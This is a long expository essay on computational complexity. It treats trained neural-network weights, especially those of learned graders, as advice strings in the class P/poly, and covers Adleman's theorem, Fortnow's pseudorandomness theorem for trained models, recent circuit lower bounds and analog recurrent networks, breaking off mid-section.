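# Trained network weights as advice strings: what circuit complexity says about learned graders

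## Machines, circuits and advice strings

In computational complexity theory, the study of how much time, memory and hardware it takes to solve problems, an *advice string* is extra information that a machine receives alongside its input. The string may depend on the length of the input but not on the input itself, so all inputs of the same length come with the same advice. Around 1980, Richard Karp and Richard Lipton introduced machines that take advice. The definition doesn't restrict how the string is produced, so it may contain facts that no machine could work out.

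Like a machine with an advice string, a trained neural network uses information that it does not compute from its input. This information is in its *weights*, the numbers set by training, which stay the same from one use to the next. Large networks have billions of them. Whether weights can actually serve as advice matters most for a *grader*, a trained model that takes a question and a proposed answer and returns a score or verdict, because people use graders where correct verdicts are hard to obtain. If weights can serve as advice, a grader might return correct verdicts that no ordinary program of comparable speed could reach, and it would be a mistake to reason about the grader as though it were such a program.

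### The fixed part of a grader

A small grader might handle only questions of the form "Is this number prime?" If one user submits 2,047 with the proposed answer "yes", the grader should reject it, since 2,047 is 23 × 89. If another user submits 2,053 with the same answer, the grader should accept it. Only the input text differs between the two requests. The network performs the same operations in the same order, using weights that were fixed before either request arrived.

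Computers store text as bits, so a question and an answer together form a string of some length n. A grader that returns accept or reject assigns one bit to each such string, so its task has the form of a *decision problem*, a yes-or-no question asked of every finite string of bits. A program solves a decision problem in *polynomial time* if its running time on inputs of length n is at most some fixed power of n, such as n² or n⁵. Complexity theorists write P for the class of decision problems that programs can solve in polynomial time, and they treat P, roughly, as the class of problems that remain practical to solve as inputs grow.

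### Circuits and circuit families

The usual formal model of a program is the Turing machine, a finite table of rules that moves a reading head along a tape. The same table works for inputs of every length, whereas a circuit takes inputs of only one length. Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, define a Boolean circuit as a diagram without loops in which bits enter at input nodes, pass through gates labelled AND, OR or NOT, and leave at an output node. The size of the circuit is its number of nodes. For example, four gates are enough to tell whether two bits differ. If the inputs are nodes 1 and 2, gate 3 is the OR of the inputs, gate 4 is their AND, gate 5 is the NOT of gate 4, and gate 6, the output, is the AND of gates 3 and 5.

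That circuit takes exactly two bits. A decision problem has inputs of every length, so solving one with circuits requires a *circuit family*, a list C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on, where Cₙ handles the inputs of length n. With no limit on size, every decision problem has such a family, because Cₙ can look up the answer in a table covering all 2ⁿ inputs. The interesting families are those in which the size of Cₙ is at most some fixed power of n, which is far too small to hold the table when n is large. The problems that these polynomial-size families solve make up the class P/poly.

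The circuits in a family need not resemble one another. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, remarks in Computational Complexity's *Favorite Theorems* (2006) that C₂₇ "may have no relation whatsoever to" C₂₈. A family is *uniform* if one efficient program can write out the circuit for every length, and *nonuniform* if it need not have such a program. According to Bun's *Lecture Notes 13* (2023), the key conceptual difference between machines and circuits is that a machine is one algorithm for all lengths, while a circuit family may have a new algorithm for each. Programmers sometimes do a mild version of the latter. Lecture notes from the University of Toronto (2013) give the example of someone who writes code with inputs of a particular size in mind and builds in statistics, or a hunch, about those inputs.

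### Machines that take advice

Karp and Lipton arrived at the same class from the side of machines. In the model that Karp and Lipton (1982), in *Turing machines that take advice*, made standard, a machine M comes with a sequence of strings a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on. On an input x of length n, the machine receives both x and aₙ. It solves a decision problem if, for every n and for every x of length n,

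M(x, aₙ) accepts exactly when the right answer for x is yes.

The advice string aₙ depends only on the input length n, so the same string must work for all 2ⁿ inputs of that length. If it could depend on the input x, a single bit of advice would be enough to solve any decision problem, because that bit could be the answer. The class is called P/poly because M runs in polynomial time (the P) and the length of aₙ is polynomial in n (the poly).

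Two definitions of one class need a proof that they agree, and the proof is short enough to give in full.

Suppose first that a problem has polynomial-size circuits. For each length n, let the advice be a description of Cₙ like the four-gate list above, where each entry gives a gate's type and the nodes that feed it. Naming one node among s takes about log s bits, so a circuit of size s needs a string of about s log s bits. The machine goes down the list, computes each gate's value from earlier ones, and returns the last value. Ma (2007), in *Complexity of Computation Lecture 5*, puts the running time at the order of s². The same program works for all lengths and all problems in the class, and only the advice string changes.

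If a machine M solves the problem in t steps with advice aₙ, its run can be recorded in a table of about t rows and t columns. Each row gives the complete state of M after one step, and each cell gives the symbol on one square of the tape and whether the head is there. The head moves at most one square at a time, so each cell depends only on the cell directly above it and that cell's two neighbours. As the University of Waterloo's *Non-Uniform Computation* lecture explains, a circuit of constant size can compute one cell from those three. Copies of this circuit can fill the whole table using about t² gates. The top row contains the input and the advice. The input bits become the inputs of the new circuit. The advice bits are the same for every input of length n, so they can be wired in as constants. For example, fixing the second input of the four-gate circuit at 1 leaves a circuit that computes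 the NOT of the first.

A polynomial squared is still a polynomial, so each conversion keeps the sizes within bounds and the two definitions pick out the same problems.

The second half of the proof also applies when there is no advice. A short program that contains the rules of M can print the table of little circuits for any given n, which makes the family uniform. Arora and Barak state that the problems with uniform polynomial-size circuits are exactly those in P, provided that the program printing the circuits uses very little memory. A polynomial-size circuit family can therefore solve problems outside P only with the help of its advice strings.

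### An undecidable problem and one bit of advice

How far beyond P can strings reach? Arora and Barak answer with a problem that no program can solve, however long it runs.

Turing machines can be numbered so that Mₙ is the machine whose description is n written in binary. Given a string of n ones, the problem is to decide whether Mₙ outputs 1 on that string. If a program D answered this correctly for every n, a second program could run D on a string of n ones and output 1 exactly when D answers no. This second program is also a Turing machine, so it is Mₖ for some k. On a string of k ones, Mₖ outputs 1 exactly when D answers no, which happens exactly when Mₖ does not output 1. This is a contradiction, so D cannot exist and the problem is *undecidable*.

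With advice, the problem becomes trivial. Each length n has only one string of all ones, so one advice bit can record the answer for that length. The machine rejects if its input contains a zero and otherwise outputs the advice bit. This takes about n steps.

The machine reads the answers from the advice bits instead of working them out, which the definition of P/poly allows only because it doesn't specify how anyone would obtain those bits. Ma explains this power by noting that a circuit family is infinite and a Turing machine is finite. If the list of bits stopped at one million, the problem would be decidable, because some ordinary program contains all million bits as a table, even if nobody can say which program it is. An actual network is also finite, so the undecidable example applies only to an infinite sequence of networks. Ma also reports that theorists in 2007 generally believed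 circuits add little "interesting" power to machines.

### Testing primes with a fixed list of bases

The second example is software that people use. Like the small grader above, it tests whether an odd n-bit number N is prime.

By Fermat's little theorem, if N is prime and does not divide the whole number a, then a^(N−1) leaves remainder 1 on division by N. Composite numbers sometimes satisfy this too, so number theorists use a stricter test. Let N − 1 = 2^s × d with d odd. Then N passes the test for base a if a^d leaves remainder 1, or if one of a^d, a^(2d), a^(4d), ..., a^(2^(s−1) × d), each the square of the one before, leaves remainder N − 1, which acts as −1. Every odd prime passes for every base it does not divide, because modulo a prime only 1 and −1 have square 1.

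For N = 2,047, N − 1 is 2 × 1,023, so d is 1,023 and there is only one power to examine. The number passes with base 2 because 2¹¹ is 2,048, which leaves remainder 1, and 1,023 is a multiple of 11, so 2^1,023 also leaves remainder 1. This makes 2,047 a *strong pseudoprime* to base 2, a composite that passes the test. Base 3 shows that it is composite, since 3^1,023 leaves remainder 1,565.

For any odd composite N, at least three quarters of the bases below N expose it as composite. The commonly used Miller–Rabin test therefore draws bases at random and accepts a small chance of error. For numbers of limited size, a fixed list of bases can eliminate that error. Zhang (2001), in *Finding strong pseudoprimes to several bases*, points out that if we know the smallest composite that passes for every base in a list, those bases give an error-free test for all smaller numbers, and a faster one than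 the rival methods Zhang names. PrimePages' *strong probable prime* lists several such results. The bases 2, 7 and 61 are enough to test every number below 4,759,123,141, which includes all 32-bit numbers. Sorenson and Webster (2015), in *Strong Pseudoprimes to Twelve Prime Bases*, showed that the first thirteen primes, 2 to 41, are enough for every number below 3,317,044,064,679,887,385,961,981, which includes all numbers up to 81 bits.

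A list of bases is an advice string. It is short, it is the same for every number of a given length, and the person running the test need not know why it works. Most of the work is in finding the limits, which Sorenson and Webster did on a university's cluster supercomputer. By their estimate, the time to search all numbers up to B grows roughly as B^(2/3), so every three further bits multiply the work by about four. Using the result takes thirteen rounds of powers and squares. Theorists find advice useful as a model in large part because it captures this difference between the work of preparation and the work of use. *Provable learning separation for predicting time-evolution of quantum many-body systems* (2026) recommends advice classes for analysing machine learning because there, too, a resource-intensive preparatory stage precedes a less demanding stage of use.

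### One random string for every input

The prime test is a special case of a general result. Adleman (1978) proved in *Two Theorems on Random Polynomial Time* that advice can replace randomness for algorithms that err only on one side, and Charles Bennett and John Gill extended the result to algorithms that may err on both. Textbooks call the extended result Adleman's theorem.

BPP is the class of problems that randomised algorithms can solve efficiently. A problem belongs to BPP if some polynomial-time machine, given any input x and a string r of random bits, returns the right answer for at least two thirds of the possible strings r. The strings that work for one input may fail for another, and the definition alone gives no reason to expect a single r to work for all inputs.

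Suppose we run the machine 48n times on an input x of length n, with fresh random bits each time, and take the majority verdict. The random bits for all the runs form one bundle R, still of polynomial length. A standard bound on how often the majority is wrong shows that, for each x, at most one bundle in eⁿ gives the wrong verdict, where e is about 2.718.

We can draw a table with a row for each of the 2ⁿ inputs and a column for each possible bundle, and put a cross wherever the bundle makes the machine give the wrong verdict on the input. Each row has crosses in at most a fraction 1/eⁿ of the columns. The total number of crosses is therefore at most 2ⁿ/eⁿ times the number of columns. Since 2 is less than e, there are fewer crosses than columns, so at least one column has no cross. With that column's bundle, the machine gives the right verdict on every input of length n, so the bundle can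 serve as the advice string for that length. Hence BPP is contained in P/poly.

For 10-bit inputs, there are 1,024 rows and e¹⁰ is about 22,026, so more than 95 per cent of the columns have no crosses. At 100 bits, fewer than one column in twenty trillion has a cross.

### A string that exists and a string in hand

Adleman's argument proves only that a good string exists. Lyuu (2009), teaching the theorem, stresses that the proof is nonconstructive and that no efficient way of generating the circuits was known. A string drawn at random is almost certainly good, but the obvious way to confirm this is to check all 2ⁿ inputs. A method that efficiently produced a guaranteed string for every input length would make the advice unnecessary and prove that P equals BPP. Lyuu thought this equality unlikely. Fortnow leans toward it in Computational Complexity's *AI and the Power of Nonuniform Circuits*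 (2025), where he supposes that pseudorandom generators, which are programs that stretch a short seed into bits that pass for random, could probably do whatever hidden random strings can.

With primes one can put figures on the gap. Take numbers of up to 81 bits again.

The counting argument applies directly. A composite survives one random base with probability at most 1/4, so it survives 81 of them with probability at most 1 in 4⁸¹. There are fewer than 2⁸¹ composites to catch, so all but about one in 2⁸¹ lists of 81 bases, drawn at random from a wide enough range, catch every one, though the argument does not prove that any particular list does. The computer search verified one list of thirteen bases, but only for numbers below the limit it reached.

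What mathematicians lacked until lately was a rule that delivers a certified list for every length. Sorenson and Webster cite a bound that supplies one on condition that the extended Riemann hypothesis holds, a statement about the zeros of certain functions that govern how primes are distributed. Under that hypothesis, the smallest composite that passes for each of the first m primes is at least e^√(m/2), so about n² primes are enough for n-bit numbers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a proof, found with Anthropic's Claude, of the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, the family that matters here. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the machine checks of it finished without error. A few lines of code can therefore print a list of bases with a proof behind it for any length. At 81 bits the rule calls for 6,305 primes where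 thirteen would do, but it never runs out. What was advice has become the output of a program. (The question whether primality lies in P had a positive answer already, by a different method: Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena found a polynomial-time test in 2002.)

The bits for the undecidable problem are at the opposite extreme. The right string exists, since each bit is either 0 or 1, but no program can print the sequence.

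Karp and Lipton were interested in a case between these. Satisfiability, or SAT, asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true, and a polynomial-time program for it would show that P equals NP. Whether P equals NP was still an open question in December 2026, when Fortnow discussed it in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Karp and Lipton observed that P and NP could conceivably differ while SAT remained tractable in another sense. For every length there might be a very short program that quickly handles all formulas of that length, with no general method for producing the programs. They also proved that this would collapse a hierarchy of supposedly harder problems, which is a reason to doubt it. Arora and Barak describe what this would mean for engineers. If a small circuit existed that solved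 a standard form of SAT for up to 100,000 variables, it would still have to be found, and a government might finance something like the Manhattan Project to find it, put it on a chip, and threaten every encryption scheme that does not use a huge key.

### The network as a machine with advice

The grader can now take its place beside the prime test.

| Part | Prime test | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | the procedure of powers and squares | the architecture, with the program that runs it |
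| Advice string | the list of bases | the weights |
| Input | the number N | the prompt: a question and a proposed answer |
| Output | prime or composite | accept or reject |

The *architecture* is the arrangement of layers and operations that engineers choose before training and that training does not change. With random weights it cannot grade usefully, much as the circuit evaluator does nothing useful without a circuit. Computers store each weight to a limited number of digits, so the weights form a string of bits. A billion 16-bit weights, for example, make a string of 16 billion bits. Additions and multiplications on such numbers reduce to AND, OR and NOT gates, so one can also treat the architecture and weights together as a circuit with the weights wired in. The equivalence proof shows that choosing between the two descriptions is a matter of convenience.

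If an operator places the same marking instructions before every question, those instructions count as advice along with the weights, even though the network receives them as text. If the grader's verdict is partly random but correct on each input at least two thirds of the time, Adleman's argument shows that one well-chosen set of random bits could be fixed as advice and replace the random draws for all inputs of a given length.

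The formal definition allows a new advice string for every input length n, while a grader uses the same weights for all prompts up to some maximum length. This difference does not matter in principle, because a single string can contain the advice for every length up to the maximum and remain polynomially long. But P/poly concerns what happens as n grows without bound, and any given network has a maximum input length. Applying the class therefore requires imagining a sequence of networks, each larger than the last and with its own weights. Fortnow has such a sequence in mind when he writes of larger circuits that engineers retrain as technology improves.

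The mapping guarantees less about correctness than it may seem to. P/poly requires the right answer on every input, and trained graders make mistakes. The grader's own verdicts and the correct verdicts therefore define two different decision problems. Any sequence of polynomial-size networks trivially solves the problem defined by its own verdicts, since whatever the networks output counts as the answer. This does not show whether the correct verdicts lie in P/poly, let alone whether the weights in use are an advice string that yields them.

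The definition of P/poly also does not specify where advice comes from, but a network's weights come from training. Pathak, in *Paper Review*, a commentary on a later paper by Fortnow, suggests thinking of training as the process that finds the polynomial-size advice. Training is a physical computation with limited resources, and it works from examples, so it cannot simply select a string that a counting argument has shown to exist.

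## The view that trained weights are an advice string

Lance Fortnow came to regard trained weights as advice after changing his mind about how much nonuniformity matters. Nearly all the programs people write are uniform, such as graph algorithms, which work the same way on twenty nodes as on twenty million (Fortnow, *Machine Learning and Complexity*, Computational Complexity, 2026). Theorists had to allow for nonuniform circuits in their proofs, but programmers hardly ever used them except to hide random bits, and nonuniformity looked like a technicality to Fortnow. In October 2025 he wrote on Computational Complexity that neural networks had changed this, since their learned weights act as nonuniform circuits. *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* (Fortnow, 2026) gives the full argument, with a formal model of a trained network and a theorem about it.

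### Cost, data and capability

Part of the argument concerns the amount of computation. A trained model answers in seconds, or in minutes if it reasons at length, while training takes months and runs through hundreds of trillions of tokens (a token is a short piece of text, three or four bytes on average). Nobody could repeat the training for every question. The prime test also divides the work into a long computation done once in advance and a short one for each number.

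Fortnow concedes that it would be a stretch to call training time exponential in the input length, and that the learning procedure itself is typically uniform. These concessions weaken his argument, because P allows any polynomial running time, whether n² or n²⁰. If training took polynomial time and started from only the length n, an ordinary program could train the network and then answer the question, all in polynomial time. Lengthy training therefore isn't enough to show that such a program couldn't compute the weights. In Pathak's reading, training is so long and arduous that a modeller should not assume it is efficient in n, and P/poly avoids that assumption.

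The training data provide a better argument for this view. Fortnow describes the weights as a lossy compression of the training text, and his figures support this. A hundred trillion tokens at three bytes each take up 300 trillion bytes, and a trillion 16-bit weights take up two trillion, so the text is at least 150 times as large as the weights. The text contains measurements, historical records and human judgements that no program could derive from the number n. The weights therefore carry information from outside the computation, and to that extent they resemble advice in the strict sense.

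Fortnow finds his remaining reason the hardest to put into mathematics. As engineers train on more data, models reason better and hallucinate less, so new weights amount to an algorithm that computes in a different way. That is true, but so does any software update, which nobody takes as evidence that a program is nonuniform.

A reader commenting on the October 2025 Computational Complexity post drew another lesson from the same progress. Fortnow had used TC0, the class of problems solvable by polynomial-size, constant-depth circuits with majority gates, as a rough model of a neural network. The reader observed that networks had so far solved only problems that humans can solve, and suggested that wherever a TC0 circuit for a problem exists, some algorithm can find it or a good approximation. The observation is out of date, since AI systems have now proved theorems that people had failed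 to prove for decades. The suggestion is still relevant because it makes what training can find the surprising part, rather than what small circuits can do. A network that performs well shows that good weights exist and that training found them, but not that a uniform program would have failed.

### One point on a curve

P/poly permits only advice of polynomial length, so Fortnow compares the number of weights with the input length. He puts the largest models at about a trillion weights and the input length at about a million tokens, the size of the context window (the longest text a model can take in at once). He says the number of weights lies between the square and the cube of the input length, though these round figures give exactly the square. The exponent also depends on the units. At 16 bits per weight and 28 bits per token, the weights come to 1.6 × 10¹³ bits and the input to 2.8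 × 10⁷ bits, which lowers the exponent to about 1.8.

One pair of numbers cannot show polynomial growth, whatever the units. If n is a context length of a million tokens, a trillion weights is n², but it is also a million times n, and it is within ten per cent of the exponential 2^(n/25,000). At two million tokens, the three formulas give four trillion weights, two trillion, and about 10²⁴. Only a sequence of models could distinguish them, and even a sequence might mislead, because engineers can lengthen a context window without adding weights.

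Another reader of the October post raised similar doubts, asking why it assumed constant depth when each new frontier model seemed to have more layers than the last, and how the number of weights had grown with the context window. Fortnow replied on Computational Complexity that it is "admittedly hard to match asymptotics with real-world implementations". He had the impression that networks were trending shallower and wider, though shallow still meant hundreds of layers. His paper of the following April repeats the warning about reasoning at a fixed length but proceeds with its analysis anyway.

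A trillion weights cannot store a separate verdict for every possible prompt, because a table with one bit for each possible 28-million-bit input would need 2^28,000,000 entries. That number has more than eight million digits, and the table would be far larger than the weights can hold.

### A trained model as a distribution

A language model gives a probability for each possible next token, and these probabilities determine a probability for every text up to the maximum length. Fortnow therefore models a trained network as a probability distribution μ over strings of n bits, and asks how hard μ is to work with.

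A distribution is *sampleable* if an efficient program can draw strings from it. It is *computable* if an efficient program can also take any string x and return the total probability of all strings up to x in alphabetical order. Next-token prediction makes a distribution computable, which is the stronger property. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.6 to a first bit of 1, then 0.5 to a 0, then 0.2 to a 1. The string 101 has probability 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.06. The strings before it are those that begin with 0, which have total probability 0.4, and 100, which has probability 0.24. The total up to and including 101 is 0.7. For n bits, computing this total takes about n predictions instead of a sum over as many as 2ⁿ strings.

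Fortnow also allows the program polynomial advice, since the predictions depend on weights. This makes the distribution *P/poly-computable*. A network of about a hundred layers cannot perform every polynomial-time computation in one pass, so he relies on written reasoning or executed code for the rest. He also requires that no string be too improbable. Networks convert their internal scores z into probabilities with the softmax formula, which gives token i the probability e^(zᵢ) divided by the sum of e^(zⱼ) over all tokens j. These probabilities are never zero, and if the scores are of moderate size, every n-bit string has probability at least 2^(−n^k) for some fixed k. Fortnow calls this polynomially bounded *max-entropy*, where max-entropy is the largest value of log₂(1/μ(x)).

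Requiring a distribution to be computable is a real restriction, because some distributions are easy to sample but not computable. A one-way function f is easy to compute and hard to invert. Anyone can sample pairs (f(x), x) by choosing x at random and computing f(x). If the distribution of these pairs were computable, Pathak explains, one could invert f by recovering x from f(x) a bit at a time, checking at each step which continuation has a probability above zero. Pathak presents it as a paradox that networks model the world rather well, even though the world produces data by processes that are easy to run forwards and many such processes have no computable distribution.

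### Training on pseudorandom data

Fortnow's theorem concerns an extreme case, data from a cryptographic pseudorandom generator. By definition, every efficient test for randomness, including tests that use polynomial advice, accepts the generator's outputs and truly random strings with probabilities that differ by a *negligible* amount, one that falls below 1/n^c for every fixed c as n grows.

Let D be the distribution of the generator's outputs, U the uniform distribution on n-bit strings, and μ the distribution of a model trained on D. The standard measure of how badly μ fits D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

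KL(D‖μ) = the average of log₂(D(x)/μ(x)) over strings x drawn from D.

The KL divergence is zero if the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, and training usually amounts to making it small. Fortnow proves that if μ is P/poly-computable with polynomially bounded max-entropy, and KL(D‖μ) ≤ KL(D‖U), where D is pseudorandom and U is uniform, then KL(U‖μ) is negligible. This means that a model that fits pseudorandom data at least as well as coin tosses do must be almost indistinguishable from coin tosses, even to an observer with unlimited computing power.

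The proof uses the code length of x, log₂(1/μ(x)), which is roughly the number of bits needed to encode x using the model. Every string has code length n under the uniform distribution, so let f(x) be the code length of x under μ minus n.

- Averaged over truly random strings, f equals KL(U‖μ), which is never below zero.
- Averaged over the generator's outputs, f equals KL(D‖μ) − KL(D‖U), which by assumption is not above zero.
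- The two averages must nearly agree. If they did not, one could build a test that computes the code length of a string and accepts with probability equal to that length divided by n^k. It would accept random strings noticeably more often than outputs, and so break the generator.

The average over random strings is therefore nonnegative and negligible, as claimed. Computability lets the test run, and the bound on max-entropy keeps its acceptance probability between 0 and 1. Fortnow also treats models without that bound by mixing in a tiny share of the uniform distribution. The conclusion is then slightly weaker, namely that μ and U differ negligibly in the total probability they give to any set of strings.

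To illustrate the theorem, which is asymptotic, suppose a generator stretches 128-bit seeds into distinct 1,000-bit strings. The true distribution D would give an average code length of 128 bits, and coin tosses would give 1,000. The same inequalities show that no model of Fortnow's kind can get more than negligibly below 1,000, so training can recover almost none of the 872 bits of structure.

A reader commenting on the Computational Complexity post that announced the paper asked whether models can approximate a generator only if its outputs are statistically close to uniform, and whether any interesting generator's outputs are not. No generator that stretches its seed has outputs close to uniform, because even one extra bit makes at least half of all strings impossible as outputs. The model matches the generator only in the sense that an efficient observer cannot tell them apart. Fortnow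 thinks machine learning in general works this way, treating what it cannot compute as chance, much as people treat a coin toss.

Pathak states a more general version, which replaces U with any P/poly-computable distribution ν that efficient tests cannot distinguish from the data. With log₂(ν(x)/μ(x)) as the function f, the same proof shows that a model which minimises KL(D‖μ) is negligibly close to ν. This resolves the paradox only where such a ν exists, and none exists for the pairs (f(x), x). If one did, we could give it the beginning f(x), draw an ending from it, and check the ending by computing f. The check would almost always succeed on pairs drawn from ν. If it also succeeded on real pairs, this procedure would invert the one-way function. If it failed on real pairs, it would distinguish them from pairs drawn from ν.

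For a grader the consequence is concrete. Suppose the question is whether a given string came from a certain generator. No weights of polynomial size will let the grader accept the outputs and reject nearly all other strings, because such a grader would itself be a test that breaks the generator. If the proposed answer includes the seed, the task becomes easy, since the grader need only run the generator and compare. Advice can hold a fact that serves every input of a given length, as the list of prime bases does. Here each output has its own seed, there are exponentially many seeds, and one string has to serve them all. (A single cipher key that never changes is a different matter, because weights could contain it.)

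None of this shows that trained weights are advice in a sense that exceeds ordinary programs. The theorem holds for everything in P/poly, including uniform programs, so it limits the view but doesn't support it. It also assumes that some generators withstand tests with advice, which nobody has proved. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, expects some of the algorithms that AI is now producing to break cryptosystems in current use. Such a break could remove particular generators from the theorem's scope, but the theorem would still hold for any that survived. The existence of even one generator that withstands these tests would imply that NP is not contained in P/poly, because a seed is a short, checkable proof that a string is an output. Nobody can yet prove anything close to that about nonuniform circuits.

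### Lower bounds for general circuits

An unconditional limit on graders would have to hold for every choice of weights. In December 2026 Fortnow wrote on the Computational Complexity blog that a proof of P ≠ NP would need to show that every possible set of weights fails on a problem like Clique, which might ask for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Strictly speaking, this describes the stronger statement that NP is not contained in P/poly. Karp and Lipton raised the possibility that good advice could exist for each input length even if P ≠ NP.

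Hard problems are plentiful, since a random Boolean function needs circuits of exponential size with high probability (*Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness*, 2026). It is difficult to prove that a particular problem needs circuits this large. For uniform programs, theorists can often go through a list of all programs and define a problem that each one gets wrong on some input, as in the proof of undecidability. This method is hard to apply to nonuniform families because there is no such list for them.

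Progress for general circuits has therefore been slow. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (Chukhin, Gajulapalli and colleagues, 2026) puts the best lower bound for a problem in P, as of early November 2026, at about 3.5n gates, up from 3.1n. For satisfiability, the bound in *A (17/7−o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT* (2026) is about 2.43n. On 24 November OpenAI released a proof of a faster-than-linear lower bound for element distinctness, the problem in P of deciding whether all the numbers in a list differ. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) checked by computer the step from OpenAI's networks to ordinary circuits. According to the audit, the problem needs more than a constant times n(log n)^η gates for some η above zero. The proof gives no value for η. Placing a problem outside P/poly requires a bound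 that outgrows n², n³ and every other fixed power of n.

Another route to a lower bound starts from a faster algorithm. The exponential-time hypothesis held that every algorithm for 3-SAT, which is satisfiability for formulas made of three-variable clauses, needs at least 2^(cn) steps on n variables, for some constant c above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n. *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting* (Wu and Wang, 2026) explains how such an algorithm leads to a lower bound. The argument starts with a problem that a machine able to guess can solve in 2ⁿ steps but not in 2^(n/2), and translates the machine's computation into an enormous 3-SAT formula. If a small circuit could produce any requested bit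 of a satisfying assignment, the machine could guess that circuit and use the fast algorithm to count the clauses its assignment violates. A count of zero would confirm the answer in fewer than 2^(n/2) steps, which contradicts the choice of problem, so no such small circuit exists.

The bits of that assignment define a problem in E^NP, the class of problems solvable in 2^(O(n)) steps given instant answers to NP questions. The resulting bound is only about n√(log n) gates. Wu and Wang show that it still holds if the circuit may also contain up to a small constant times n/log n vote-counting gates, whereas a TC0 circuit may contain any polynomial number of them.

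Lower bounds beyond every polynomial are known only for larger classes. *Near-Maximum Circuit Lower Bounds for Exponential Time with Merlin-Arthur Queries* (2026) recounts a 1998 proof that MA_EXP is not contained in P/poly. In MA_EXP, every yes-answer has an exponentially long proof that a randomised verifier can check. If the verifier may not use randomness, the class is NEXP, for which no such bound is known. Fortnow wrote in his April paper that nobody can rule out that P/poly contains NEXP. In November, Chukhin and colleagues still had no proof that, for every fixed k, some problem in NE, a smaller relative of NEXP, needs circuits of size at least n^k. Separating NEXP from P/poly would supply one. Fortnow noted in October 2025 that nobody could show that NEXP lies outside even nonuniform TC0. On the published record, the separations of NEXP from P/poly and from TC0 were both still open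 in early December 2026.

Nobody has proved that TC0 does not contain NEXP, but this is not evidence that it does. Fortnow thinks it would be incredibly surprising if TC0 contained NEXP, or even P. Still, for every class of questions up to NEXP, no theorem rules out weights that would make a grader reliable.

### Why VP ≠ VNP leaves the Boolean question open

The best-known lower bound of the autumn concerns *algebraic circuits*, whose gates add and multiply numbers instead of combining bits. For a 2 × 2 table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger tables follow the same pattern, with one product for each way of choosing exactly one entry from each row and column. The determinant has polynomial-size algebraic circuits. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent does not, a conjecture known as VP ≠ VNP.

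Anthropic released a proof on 23 November 2026, and OpenAI released another later that day. Aaronson (2026) compares them in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Anthropic's lower bound on the size of circuits for the permanent of an n × n table is exponential in (log n)^(4/3), and OpenAI's is exponential in (log n)^(5/4). Any fixed power n^c equals 2^(c log n), so both bounds eventually exceed every polynomial, but they are far below the size of the best known circuits, about 2ⁿ. The proofs cover all number systems except those of characteristic 2, where 1 + 1 = 0 and the permanent equals the determinant.

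A lower bound for purely algebraic circuits does not carry over to neural networks. Networks consist largely of additions and multiplications, but they also contain steps that are not algebraic in this sense, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. With those steps, they can compute AND, OR and NOT.

In *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow explains why the result does not carry over to Boolean circuits in general either. Algebraic circuits may be much weaker than Boolean ones. For instance, an efficient randomised test can tell whether a VP circuit computes anything other than zero, while the corresponding question for Boolean circuits is NP-complete even at depth two. Also, the true Boolean counterpart of VP ≠ VNP would be only that circuits of polynomial size and depth about (log n)² cannot count the solutions of NP problems. Proving that would be a major result, but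 a weaker one than separating NP from P/poly.

A few weeks earlier, Chukhin and colleagues had proved a theorem connecting Boolean and algebraic circuits. Either some problem in NE needs Boolean circuits of nearly the maximum size, at least 2ⁿ/(2n), or a version of VP ≠ VNP holds in which circuits may use only the constants 1 and −1. If that version were false, NEXP would be outside P/poly. But Chukhin and colleagues also show that VP ≠ VNP over any single field implies it. The November proofs therefore established the algebraic alternative, so the theorem no longer implies anything about Boolean circuits.

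Complexity theorists disagree about how soon the Boolean questions will be settled. Aaronson wrote on 25 November that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. Fortnow had written the day before that it remained far out of reach for both people and machines. When he repeated this in December, a reader of the blog Computational Complexity objected that people might once have said the same of Kepler's conjecture on packing spheres, which mathematicians eventually proved even though the proof also had to rule out every alternative.

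## The view that real-valued weights take networks beyond ordinary machines

Fortnow's case for treating weights as advice depends on an imagined sequence of ever larger networks, since any actual network has a maximum input length. *Analog Computation via Neural Networks* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1994) studies a model that needs no such sequence, because one network of fixed size handles inputs of every length. The network's weights provably serve as advice strings, but the proof requires a weight with infinitely many digits.

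### Networks with real weights

The network in this model is *recurrent*, meaning that its units feed their values back into one another, so it can run for as many steps as a problem takes. Each unit i has a value xᵢ between 0 and 1. At every step all units update together by the rule

new xᵢ = σ(Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ + Σⱼ bᵢⱼuⱼ + cᵢ),

where the u's are the current input bits and the a's, b's and c's are the weights. The function σ replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1, and leaves other numbers alone. The input arrives one bit per step on one line, and a second line signals when it has ended.

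The power of such a network depends on which numbers its weights can be. If they are all whole numbers, each unit's value is always 0 or 1, and the network is a *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed amount of memory. If the weights can be fractions, a unit's value can gain more and more digits as the network runs, and those digits can store the whole tape of a Turing machine. In polynomial time, networks with fractional weights solve exactly the problems in P, while networks with arbitrary real weights solve exactly those in P/poly, even if all but one of their weights are fractions. Given exponential time, real-weight networks can solve every decision problem.

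### An infinite list of circuits in one number

*The ARNN model relativises P = NP and P ≠ NP* (Costa and Leong, 2013) gives a code for storing a string of bits in a single number. The code writes the bit 1 as the base-4 digit 3 and the bit 0 as the base-4 digit 1, so the bits 1, 0, 1 become 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64, or 55/64.

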